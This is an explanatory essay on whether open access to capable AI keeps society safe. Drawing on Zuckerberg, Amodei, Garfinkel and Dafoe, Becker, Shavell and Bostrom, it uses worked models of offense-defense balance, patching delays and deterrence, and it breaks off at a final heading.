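# If Everyone Becomes More Capable, Do Deterrence and Policing Still Work?

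## What is the argument that equal access keeps everyone safe?

According to the equal-access argument, a powerful technology can safely go to everyone because the police, governments and companies that guard against its misuse gain as much from it as criminals do. Everyday examples give this some support, since the police have cars just as bank robbers do, and banks' fraud departments have telephones and computers just as fraudsters do. In the 2020s the argument has become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about whether companies should publish their most capable models.

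When a company releases a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, and the company cannot recall it. People call such a model open-weight or, more loosely, open source. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor customers and block those who misuse the model.

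### Zuckerberg's case and the replies to it

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, reported by TIME and published with a new generation of Meta's Llama models. On accidental harm, he argued that outsiders can inspect and repair open systems, which he believes has made open-source software more secure than closed software. On deliberate misuse, he argued that governments and large companies would use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors. As long as everyone has similar generations of models, he wrote, institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute".

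The argument relies less on equality than its name suggests. Suppose a gang can afford to run ten copies of a model, and a bank can afford to run ten thousand copies of the same one. Sharing the model prevents the gang from having a better one than the bank, but the bank's protection then comes from an inequality, its larger supply of computing power. Zuckerberg relies further on inequality in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), where he expects defenders to have better models too in some cases.

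The strongest part of the argument is that restricting access may not keep the best AI from hostile states. Zuckerberg doubted that most technology companies could stop China from stealing their weights. If he is right, a world of closed models leaves a few large companies and some hostile states with the best AI, while universities, startups and small businesses go without. He also considers it dangerous to concentrate so much power in a few companies. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, replied in TIME that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal and proposes "to just give it to them for free". But this reply treats two kinds of attacker as one. A state with a capable intelligence service may get the weights either way, so publishing them gives it little, but a small criminal group could never have stolen them. For that group, the case for equal access depends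 entirely on the claim that defenders with more computing power will keep it in check.

Zuckerberg himself does not support unlimited openness. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that Zuckerberg had come to think this care was necessary because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

An early reply came from Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent", he told TIME, and he expected the most authoritarian states to turn models like Llama against their own people. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation threaten countries with young institutions and little money far more than they threaten Silicon Valley. Both points challenge Zuckerberg's reasoning, which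 covers a large defender facing a small attacker. When a government breaks into a journalist's phone or a rich gang attacks a rural clinic, the premise that more computing power wins favors the attacker.

A different objection, and to my knowledge of the dispute the weightier one, would be out of place without its author's own starting point.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei accepts the premise that everyone can rent a genius-level AI, but denies that the effects cancel out. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps the weights closed. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually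 lacks the skill. The same AI assistant would add a little to the biologist's ability but give the loner almost everything he was missing.

Amodei concedes that this may not end in attacks. Violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or find disease an unappealing weapon. He would even bet that no attack would happen as soon as one became widely possible. But he considers their reluctance "very flimsy protection", since one exception among millions of users over several years is enough for an attack.

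### The terms of the dispute

*Uplift* is how much a technology increases what a person or group can do. Satellite navigation, for example, lets a newcomer to a city find her way nearly as well as a veteran taxi driver. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas of biology relevant to weapons.

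*Equal uplift*, the case in which a technology reaches attackers and defenders alike, can mean three quite different things. Suppose a defender starts with ten units of ability and an attacker with one:

| What the technology does | Defender | Attacker | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies both by five | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1, as before |
| Adds twenty to both | 30 | 21 | about 1.4 to 1 |
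| Levels both at one hundred | 100 | 100 | none |

Zuckerberg's argument relies on multiplication, because whoever can run more of the same model gets more from it. Amodei's loner is a case of leveling. Much of their disagreement is about which row of the table describes AI, and the answer could differ between, say, fraud and virology.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity. A power company cannot supply bakeries but refuse counterfeiters unless someone first identifies them. Restricting such a technology therefore has a large downside, because nearly everyone who loses access is harmless.

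Societies discourage harmful acts in two main ways. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens a penalty afterwards, as a speeding fine does. It assumes that people weigh what they would gain against what they could lose. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, reports that the chance of being caught matters far more than the harshness of the sentence. *Deterrence by denial* makes the act look unlikely to succeed. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan gives the example of cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat persuading a car thief to try elsewhere. Because the thief moves on to another target, one owner's precautions may do nothing for the street as a whole. Military strategists make the same distinction. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the political scientist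 John Mearsheimer, who says that punishment often means threatening an enemy's population and industry, while denial means convincing the enemy that he will fail on the battlefield.

*Preventive policing* stops an act before it happens, through surveillance, licensing, screening or physical barriers. For example, a pharmacist may refuse to sell a dangerous drug without a prescription. Unlike deterrence, preventive policing can stop people whom no threat would discourage.

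The *offense-defense balance* is, informally, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. It depends on the attacker: the same bicycle lock can stop a teenager with pliers but fail against a professional with an angle grinder. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. We therefore can't answer whether AI favors attackers without specifying who is attacking whom, and for what.

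### Four conditions

Equal access keeps people safe only if four things hold:

1. Both sides get the technology.
2. It helps both sides as much.
3. The harm stays within what punishment can deter.
4. Institutions adopt the technology in time.

Evidence on whether access is equal has to come from comparing the models defenders actually run with those investigators find criminals using. Surveys of clinics, schools, small firms and police forces, including their budgets and staffing, would cover the defenders. If both groups use models of similar strength, the condition of equal access holds. If criminals adopt each new model within weeks and clinics take years, it fails, even if the clinics were free to use the same models. The comparison should also include computing power, since Zuckerberg counts on defenders having more of it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American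 Security, a Washington think tank, lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that may favor attackers in cyberspace, which counts against treating the price of computing as a safeguard.

Whether the help is equal is harder to measure. A fair test would give the same model to attackers and defenders of the same system and compare how much each improves. Outside the laboratory, one can compare how quickly attackers exploit a newly found software flaw with how quickly owners repair it. There are reasons to expect attackers to benefit more. CNAS notes that defenders must secure every one of the many places where an attacker might get in, while an attacker needs only one opening. Miotti makes the same point and adds that a virus can kill within days, while getting a treatment to people can take years. The attacker's advantage of needing one opening matters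 most when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. It matters less when defenders can survive losses, as a shop can survive weekly thefts, or when an attacker must get past several defenses, such as a fence, an alarm and a guard. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects forty-four ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Evidence that the help is unequal for one kind of attack therefore does not show that it is unequal for another.

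Evidence that punishment is enough to keep people safe would show that those who could do the worst damage still fear arrest, and that the damage any one of them can do before arrest remains bearable. Punishment would not be enough if people who do not care what happens to them could easily cause mass harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, their existence makes deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. His point holds even if very few such people exist, so low rates of ordinary crime are weak evidence against it.

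History, as well as forecasting, can help show whether institutions respond to misuse of a new technology in time. The relevant measures are how many years passed between the first serious misuse of an earlier technology and an effective response, and how much harm occurred in between. A short gap with modest losses is evidence that institutions can keep up, while a response that came only after the technology had changed again is evidence against it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei expects them to have trouble. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely managing one sensible line of code to producing most of the software at the leading AI firms, while political institutions move far more slowly. Fast progress in AI does not by itself show that institutions will be late, because some of them can buy the same tools. Procurement records, training and new laws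 would show whether they do.

### A stable balance and adequate institutions

When Zuckerberg writes that large institutions will "check" bad actors, he could mean that the balance between attackers and defenders will stay the same, or that existing police forces, courts and laws will remain good enough. People often infer the second claim from the first without noticing, but it doesn't follow.

A little arithmetic shows why. The harm to expect in a year is roughly

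*H* = *N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *p* is the share that succeed and *h* is the average harm from each success. A stable balance, in the simplest sense, holds *p* steady. It puts no limit on *N* or *h*.

Suppose a town has 1,000 attempted frauds a year, and 2 percent succeed, with an average loss of $5,000. That makes 20 victims and $100,000 in losses, and the town's detectives have time to investigate all 20 cases. Then AI lets fraudsters make fifty times as many attempts. The banks get AI too, and their filters improve just enough to keep the success rate at 2 percent. The balance between fraudsters and banks is unchanged, but the town now has 1,000 victims and $5 million in losses a year. If the detectives work no faster, they can investigate only one case in fifty. The chance of being caught falls sharply, and since that chance is the main deterrent,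 the number of attempts may rise again. If the detectives also become fifty times faster, they can investigate every case and deter fraud as well as before, but there are still 1,000 victims.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, draws a related distinction between efficiency and effectiveness in hacking. More efficient attackers can do more, faster and with fewer resources, while more effective attackers are better at breaking in and getting the result they want. A gain in efficiency alone can raise *N* without changing *p*.

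A rise in *h* strains institutions in another way. Suppose there is one attempt a year at some crime, with the same 2 percent chance of success, so that one succeeds about every fifty years. The courts can handle car theft at that rate, but a trial can't remedy the destruction of a city. The police would have to stop the attempt beforehand, which is a different job that requires different powers.

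Existing arrangements could also keep working even if offenders gained an advantage. Shoplifters, for example, might gain a real advantage over shops, but the arrangements could still work tolerably well if each theft is small and insurers cover the losses.

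## If both sides grow equally stronger, does the balance between them stay the same?

Suppose a bank and a gang of fraudsters start using the same AI model, and each becomes twice as good at its work. Equal gains like these leave the share of attacks that succeed unchanged in some conflicts but change it a great deal in others.

A *contest success function* is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. The investment can be money, but it can also be troops, hours of work or any other measure of ability. Let *A* stand for the attacker's investment and *D* for the defender's. In the ratio form, which economists use most, the attacker's chance of success is

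*A* / (*A* + *D*)

An attacker with 1 unit of strength who faces a defender with 2 succeeds one time in three. If both double, the chance is 2 / (2 + 4), which is still one in three. Any number that multiplies both sides cancels out.

In the difference form, only the gap between the two sides matters:

1 / (1 + exp(*D* − *A*))

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. The attacker with 1 unit against the defender's 2 now succeeds about 27 percent of the time. After both sides double, the gap grows from 1 unit to 2, and the attacker's chance falls to 12 percent.

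In the difference form, doubling both sides' strength helps whichever side is already stronger, even if that is the attacker. If the attacker has 2 units and the defender has 1, doubling both raises the attacker's chance of winning from 73 to 88 percent. A rich gang attacking a rural clinic would be more likely to succeed if AI doubled the abilities of both.

The result also depends on whether the technology multiplies abilities, adds to them or levels them:

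| What the technology does | Attacker and defender | Attacker's chance, ratio form | Attacker's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 and 2 | 33% | 27% |
| Doubles both | 2 and 4 | 33% | 12% |
| Adds ten to both | 11 and 12 | 48% | 27% |
| Levels both at ten | 10 and 10 | 50% | 50% |

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that when the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, multiplying both efforts by the same number doesn't change them. When the odds depend on the difference between efforts, adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. The balance therefore stays the same only if the type of increase matches the type of conflict.

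### Which formula fits which conflict

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer complained that his colleagues had ignored the difference form. He thought the ratio form suited something like a battle on uniform ground, with full information on both sides and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He recommended the difference form for conflicts in which the loser has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He argued that in the ratio form, a side that invests nothing loses everything to an opponent who invests anything at all. Real losers usually keep something, because even an unopposed conqueror must spend effort finding the spoils and carrying them off.

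By this test, a lot of crime fits the difference form. Burglars don't know which houses contain jewelry, hackers live in countries that won't extradite them, and detectives move on to other cases. If that is right, a technology that multiplied everyone's abilities would help the police where they are already stronger than criminals and hurt them where they are weaker.

The size of this effect depends on a constant, *k*, by which Hirshleifer multiplies the gap. It measures how decisive each unit of advantage is. The figures above use a *k* of 1. With a *k* of 0.1, doubling both sides from 1 against 2 to 2 against 4 would lower the attacker's chance only from 47.5 to 45 percent.

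We can also choose between the formulas by asking how luck affects performance. Suppose each side's performance combines effort and luck, and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio form can follow if luck multiplies effort, and the difference form if luck adds to effort, though each result requires a particular distribution of luck. Added luck is like a storm that would kill the same number of men in whichever army it hit, large or small. As the armies grow, the storm matters less, so the larger army becomes more likely to win. Multiplied luck grows with the armies, so an upset remains as likely as before.

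Races tend to follow the ratio form. Jia and colleagues describe a proof that a patent race reduces to this form under certain conditions, chiefly that the firms care little about delay. A fraud investigator and a fraudster looking for the same weakness in a bank's procedures are in a similar race. If both work twice as fast, the fraudster is just as likely as before to find it first, though the race ends sooner.

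Data from real battles give some support to the ratio form. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted both formulas to 315 battles from seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of soldiers on each side. The ratio form predicted the winner correctly in 67.6 percent of the battles and the difference form in 65.4 percent, which is a small margin. Hwang also fitted a more general formula with a parameter that gives the difference form at 0 and the ratio form at 1. The best estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with the ratio form but hard to reconcile with the difference form. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative, and battles between armies of about 21,000 men are a poor guide to crimes such as phishing. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, say added luck may be as plausible as multiplied luck, depending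 on the application.

Part of the disagreement is about units. As Hwang points out, the difference form turns into the ratio form if each side's strength is measured by its logarithm. Chess ratings work similarly. A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 24 percent, whether the two players are beginners or masters, so giving everyone 200 extra points wouldn't change anyone's expected score. The claim that AI makes both sides twice as good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what doubles. The number of phishing emails, the amount of money stolen and the level of skill are different quantities, and a technology can double one of them while merely adding to another.

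### When a tool helps weak attackers most

So far both sides have received the same uplift, which equal access doesn't guarantee.

Suppose an attacker at level 1 faces a defender at level 10. In the ratio form, the attacker's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 10), or 9 percent. Both sides then get a tool that lifts everyone to at least level 8. The attacker rises to 8, while the defender, who could already do everything the tool does, stays at 10. The attacker's chance is now 8 / (8 + 10), or 44 percent. The defender would have to reach level 80 to bring it back down to 9 percent.

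The difference form gives smaller chances but a much larger proportional jump, from about 0.01 percent to 12 percent. A defender could undo that jump by rising from 10 to 17, a much smaller increase than rising to 80. So even people who agree that a tool levels abilities can disagree about how hard it would be for defenders to recover.

This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's worry about the loner. But leveling helps the weaker side, which is often the defender. In the ratio form, a clinic at level 1 loses to a professional gang at level 10 in 91 percent of cases. If the tool lifts the clinic to level 8, it loses in 56 percent. A tool that gave every small business the security skills of a large bank would help those businesses a great deal.

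Whether leveling everyone's capabilities is good for a society depends on which pairs of attackers and defenders it most needs to worry about. In the case of ransomware against clinics, leveling might be good on balance. It is bad when only a few experts could commit a crime before and the defenders were already experts, because it adds many capable attackers and hardly any capable defenders.

### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

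In the ratio and difference forms, strength is a single number. But many real defenses have to guard several separate places, which changes how the amount of investment matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe worked this out for software flaws and invasions.

Suppose a company's software contains *N* undiscovered flaws. Attackers and defenders both search for them, and each side finds one flaw per unit of effort until none are left. Defenders fix the flaws they find. If attackers find a flaw that defenders have missed, called a *zero-day*, they can exploit it.

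The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, meaning *A* of them or all *N*, whichever is smaller. The defender likewise finds min(*N*, *D*), which leaves *N* − min(*N*, *D*) flaws unfixed. If the two sides search independently, any flaw in the attacker's hands is as likely as any other to be among those the defender missed. That probability is the number of unfixed flaws divided by *N*. Multiplying the attacker's finds by this probability gives the expected number of zero-days:

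E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, but as both search more, the attacker does better at first and then worse. When both search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and extra effort mostly produces extra zero-days. There are only ten flaws, though, and once the defender has found more than half of them, each further unit of effort on both sides takes away more zero-days than it adds. At ten, the defender has found every flaw, so more searching can't help the attacker.

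Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in both sides' investment. On that reading, an AI tool could shift the balance either way, depending on where the two sides start and how good the tool is, and a mediocre tool may be more dangerous than an excellent one. For example, if each side starts with an investment of 2, a tool that doubles it raises the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4, while a tool that multiplies it by five reduces the number to zero.

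However, the expected number of zero-days can make defenders look safer than they are, because many attackers need only one way in. Suppose both sides find exactly nine of the ten flaws. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is only 0.9, down from the peak of 2.5. But there is still a 90 percent chance that the attacker has found the one flaw the defender missed and can get in, compared with 99.6 percent at an effort of 5. A company that a single break-in would ruin gets most of the benefit only when the defender finds the last flaw.

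Invasions work similarly. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender doesn't know where along a front the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points. Breaking through takes more troops than holding the line, and only so many troops can be useful in one place. Their example has ten points, a two-to-one advantage for the defender, and a limit of one unit of troops per point.

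If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. It loses twice that amount, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8. With five, none get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there. Garfinkel and Dafoe interpret the Normandy landings of 1944 this way. Allied deception made the Germans spread their forces across many plausible landing sites. With much larger armies on both sides, the Germans might have been able to hold every site.

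For both software and invasions, defenders gain the later advantage only if the number of openings is limited and a defender who fully covers an opening can hold it. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose each of a ship's interceptors has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get past hit the ship. If each side fires 10, the ship takes one hit on average. If each fires 100, it takes ten. Growth would eventually help the ship only if its interceptors could form a wall that covered every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

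This difference matters for AI because nobody knows in advance whether a given threat is more like software or more like missiles. A frozen program has a finite number of flaws, but a fraudster can tell a practically unlimited number of lies, so blocking one doesn't bring a bank noticeably closer to blocking them all.

### New flaws, shared discoveries and absent defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe state the assumptions behind the software result. The most doubtful is that no new flaws appear while both sides search. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that companies keep adding features, vendors keep changing the underlying code, and even repairs can introduce new flaws. They also cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of the products defenders must protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that new flaws can appear,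 and expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders find most flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

A simple extension adds a steady supply of flaws. Suppose ten new flaws appear each month, and each side, searching at random, takes a month on average to find any given flaw. The attacker finds half of them first, which gives it five new zero-days a month. Each stays usable for another month on average before the defender finds it too, so the attacker has about five usable zero-days at any time.

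If AI doubles both sides' speed, the attacker still wins half of the races and gets five zero-days a month, as in the ratio form. But each one lasts only half a month, so the attacker has about 2.5 at any time. This helps the defender, though zero-days never disappear, unlike when the supply of flaws was fixed. If AI also leads companies to write twice as much code, and so create twice as many flaws, the attacker gets ten new zero-days a month and again has five at any time.

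The assumption that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated errs in the other direction, making defenders look worse off than they may be. If some flaws are so much easier to find than others that everyone finds them in the same order, an attacker and a defender who each find five will find the same five. The attacker then has no zero-days, instead of an expected 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might make discoveries more alike than those of human experts, which would help defenders. This gives the equal-access argument some support. If the bank and the gang run the same model on the same code, they should find many of the same flaws, and a bank that runs it first can fix them.

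The evidence on how often discoveries overlap is old and unsettled, and all of it concerns people searching with the tools of their time. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the computer scientist Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders have found, and a 2017 RAND Corporation study that supports it but is not conclusive. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), from Harvard's Belfer Center, assembled more than 2,600 flaws to study the question because so little academic work existed. Ozment, whose dissertation covers eight years of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, had to merge some discoveries that were clearly dependent before he could test for independence.

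*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes severe flaws as often superficial and easy to spot for anyone who reads the relevant code. If so, two competent searchers should find many of the same flaws. But an attacker can also deliberately search where defenders don't. If each side found five flaws, an attacker who avoided all of the defender's would have five zero-days, twice the number expected if the two searched independently.

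Correlation doesn't help a defender who isn't searching. If the defender in the ten-flaw example stays at an effort of 2 while the attacker rises from 2 to 10, the expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 8. Murphy and Stone argue that a large part of the economy is in this defender's position. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

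Those businesses may not have been foolish to neglect security. Murphy and Stone think attacks used to need so much skilled human work that criminals never targeted most of the vulnerable companies, so a small firm could do almost nothing about security and probably avoid an attack. Cheap AI labor would remove that protection without anyone becoming better at breaking into any particular firm. Judging whether this is already happening requires looking at the evidence on AI hacking tools.

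As attackers improve, defenders will probably respond. When losses rise, any protection that costs less than the losses it prevents becomes worth buying, so a forecast in which defenders carry on as before is probably too gloomy. Murphy and Stone report that companies tend to raise their security spending sharply after a successful attack, but by then the damage has been done. They also point out that a company rarely pays for all the harm it allows, since much of the cost of a leaked credit card number falls on the customer.

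In an example from Hirshleifer's paper, two sides fight over a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, under the difference form with a *k* of 0.04. The side with more at stake invests about 66. The other does best by investing nothing and keeping the 6.7 percent of the prize it can expect anyway. A company that bears only a quarter of the losses from a break-in could reason the same way. Giving it better tools for free would help only if using them took almost no time or effort.

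### When everything speeds up except installation

In the formula for zero-days, a flaw is closed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, called a patch, and the owner of every affected computer has to install it. AI can greatly speed up the writing, but installation often depends on people, who must test the patch, agree on when to shut the system down, and get permission.

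Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. The defenders need *w* days to write the patch and *i* days to install it, while the attackers need *x* days to build a working attack. The computers are exposed for

*w* + *i* − *x* days

or not at all, if that number is negative. Say that writing the patch takes 10 days, installing it takes 20, and building the attack takes 30. The defenders finish just in time. Then AI makes both sides ten times faster at everything except installation. The patch is ready after 1 day and the attack after 3, but installation still takes 20 days, so the computers are exposed for 18 days. Both sides got exactly the same uplift, and the defenders went from safe to exposed for two and a half weeks.

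Faster tools can also shorten the exposure. If the patch had taken 30 days to write and the attack only 10 to build, the computers would have been exposed for 40 days before AI and 22 days after it. As the tools get faster, the time needed to write the patch and the time needed to build the attack both shrink toward zero, so the exposure approaches the installation time, whether it started out longer or shorter than that. How quickly institutions install patches then matters more than how fast either side's software is.

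*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, models what would happen if both patches and attacks took no time to write. After a hundred days, 30 percent more systems would be exposed than under 2022 conditions. The researchers expect more benefit from making people install patches faster, and estimate that a fivefold improvement could cut the peak number of exposed flaws by about a quarter.

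Releasing a patch can make things worse for those who are slow to install it, because it tells attackers where the flaw was. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes installing patches as already difficult for hospitals and public utilities because it disrupts their services. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, a hospital has ten times as many patches to schedule, and each patch publicly reveals a flaw that the hospital still has until it installs the patch. The LessWrong essay predicts that better flaw-finding will favor defense in the long run, for the reasons in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but that slow patching and old systems will leave people acutely vulnerable for a while.

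The delay can also come from a person's routine. A customer who checks her bank account every Sunday will catch a thief who needs ten days to move the money abroad. If AI lets the thief move it in one day and lets the bank process her complaint in a minute, she will usually be too late, unless the bank's systems detect the transfer first.

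## When does the threat of punishment stop being enough?

A bank that is slow to close a gap in its defenses still has some protection, because most people who could exploit it don't want to go to prison. The amount of protection depends on how often offenders get caught and how much they have to lose.

### What a penalty must outweigh

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the model economists still start from. It assumes that a person commits an offense when he expects more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. On this account, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, and need not have unusual desires.

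For someone who cares only about the average result, the threat of punishment works when

*c* × *f* > *g*

Here *c* is the chance of punishment, *f* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the crime. Becker also measures a prison term in money, by the value of the wages and freedom the offender loses. Suppose a thief would gain $1,000 and faces a 20 percent chance of punishment. The penalty must then exceed $5,000, or five times the gain, to deter him. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the penalty must exceed $20,000, or twenty times the gain.

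A rise in the number of crimes can lower the chance of punishment. In the earlier example, a town's detectives could investigate all 20 of its frauds a year, but only one in fifty after the number rose to 1,000. If half the investigations end in a conviction, the chance of punishment drops from 50 percent to 1 percent. The penalty needed to deter a $5,000 fraud then rises from $10,000 to $500,000.

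The threat of punishment can still deter crime when the odds of being punished are fairly low. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) cite American figures from the 1990s showing that police made an arrest for about 14 percent of burglaries and car thefts. Even if every arrest led to punishment, the penalty would have to be about seven times the gain to deter theft. For most people who might steal a television, a few months in prison is worse than that. Lawmakers also have room to raise penalties for minor offenses when the odds fall. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American fines for parking offenses and underpaid taxes are very low compared with what offenders own. Harsher penalties look cheap because they require no extra police. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to catch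 few criminals but punish them severely.

There is much less room to raise the punishment for serious crimes. A fine can't take more than the offender has, and almost half of the jail inmates in a US government survey cited by Polinsky and Shavell had incomes below $600 a month before their arrest. Prison works on people without money, but a sentence can't be longer than life. Each added year may also deter less than the one before, because offenders care less about the distant future and because much of the disgrace comes with any prison term, however short.

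Becker reached a similar result. He started from the common view among judges, which later research supports, that the likelihood of conviction deters crime more than the severity of the sentence. In his model, this is true only if offenders like risk. They would choose a 5 percent chance of twenty years in prison over a 20 percent chance of five years, although both average one year. For such people, the multiples of five and twenty are too low, because quadrupling the sentence doesn't fully make up for cutting the chance of punishment to a quarter.

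The ceiling on penalties also weakens the incentive to stop at a lesser crime. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill his victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, killing the victim can't increase it, though the police can still deter killing by searching harder for kidnappers who kill. Similarly, someone who faces life in prison for one murder can't get a longer sentence for a thousand.

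### Punishing harm, punishing risk or preventing the act

Courts can act before anyone gets hurt. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) compares penalties for causing harm with penalties for dangerous acts, such as a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers. It also considers preventing the act altogether, for example by fencing off a reservoir to keep polluters out.

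In his example, an act has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so it does harm of 100 on average. The person who commits it gains only 50, so society would be better off if he didn't. Suppose he pays a penalty only if the harm occurs. He then has a 10 percent chance of losing whatever the court can take, so the penalty deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose. Someone with assets of 200 expects to lose 20 and goes ahead. But if everyone who commits the act is caught and has to pay 100, whether or not harm occurs, the penalty deters anyone with at least 50 to lose.

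The difference grows as the harm becomes larger and rarer. The table keeps the average harm at 100 and the gain at 50:

| Harm if it occurs | Chance that it occurs | Assets needed if he pays for the harm | Assets needed if he pays for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 5,000,000 | 50 |

Someone who takes a small risk of causing an enormous disaster therefore has little to fear from a penalty that applies only if the disaster happens, unless he is very rich. Penalizing him for taking the risk, whether or not disaster follows, works much better.

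If the harm grows but its chance stays at 10 percent, even a fine for the act itself can fail. Suppose a man with assets of 500 would gain 600 by risking a harm of 1,000,000. The expected harm is now 100,000, but a court can take at most 500 from him, so no fine for the harm or for the act will deter him. Society has to threaten prison or stop him beforehand.

Shavell thinks governments regulate nuclear plants and fire safety in advance partly because an accident could cost far more than the owner has. A fire in a movie theater, for example, could kill many people. He gives a related explanation for why courts punish attempted crimes and the carrying of certain concealed weapons even when nobody gets hurt. Criminals tend to have little money and often escape, so punishing only those who succeed would deter too few.

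However, to act early, the state has to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell notes that inspectors can judge whether a hotel needs sprinklers, but not how much wood it should keep in the basement. Prevention can also cost too much. Putting a police officer in every car would stop a lot of bad driving, but Shavell calls the expense absurd. Prevention is easiest where everyone has to pass through a few places, such as airport security or a tollgate that keeps hazardous cargo out of a tunnel.

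A general-purpose technology rarely has a point at which officials can block harmful uses without also blocking harmless ones. Shavell argues that if officials can't tell which gun carriers will threaten someone, it may be better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying a gun. The same reasoning favors leaving a widely useful technology open and punishing misuse, as long as society can survive the misuse that happens before the punishment.

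### People whom no penalty deters

The inequality *c* × *f* > *g* fails for the undeterrable minority, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Some of them may expect to die in the attack, so they would have no penalty to fear.

Suppose one person in ten million would attempt mass harm if able to, whatever the punishment. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about one chance in a thousand that the group includes such a person. If a new technology gives the ability to 100 million people, the group includes ten such people on average, and almost certainly at least one. The undeterrable minority is the same share of the population in both cases, so the risk rises without anyone becoming more violent.

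The police would have trouble keeping up with such a change. If they stopped nine of the ten, one would still succeed. To bring the expected number of successful attackers back to 0.001, they would have to stop 9,999 out of every 10,000. Even a technology that made the police ten times as good at finding plotters would fall far short of that.

The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration. Bostrom finds it plausible that the share is above one in a million, which would mean at least 100 such people among the 100 million. No one can measure the share directly, because most people who might want to cause mass harm have never had the means.

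The calculation also assumes that ability and motive are unrelated. If Amodei is right that skilled people seldom want to kill on a large scale, the 10,000 experts are less likely to attack than the average suggests. If they are ten times less likely than other people to attempt mass harm, they include only 0.0001 attackers on average, and spreading their ability to 100 million ordinary people multiplies the expected number of attackers by 100,000 instead of 10,000. The spread of expertise therefore removes more protection if the people who have it now are unusually unlikely to attack.

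### Bostrom's easy nukes

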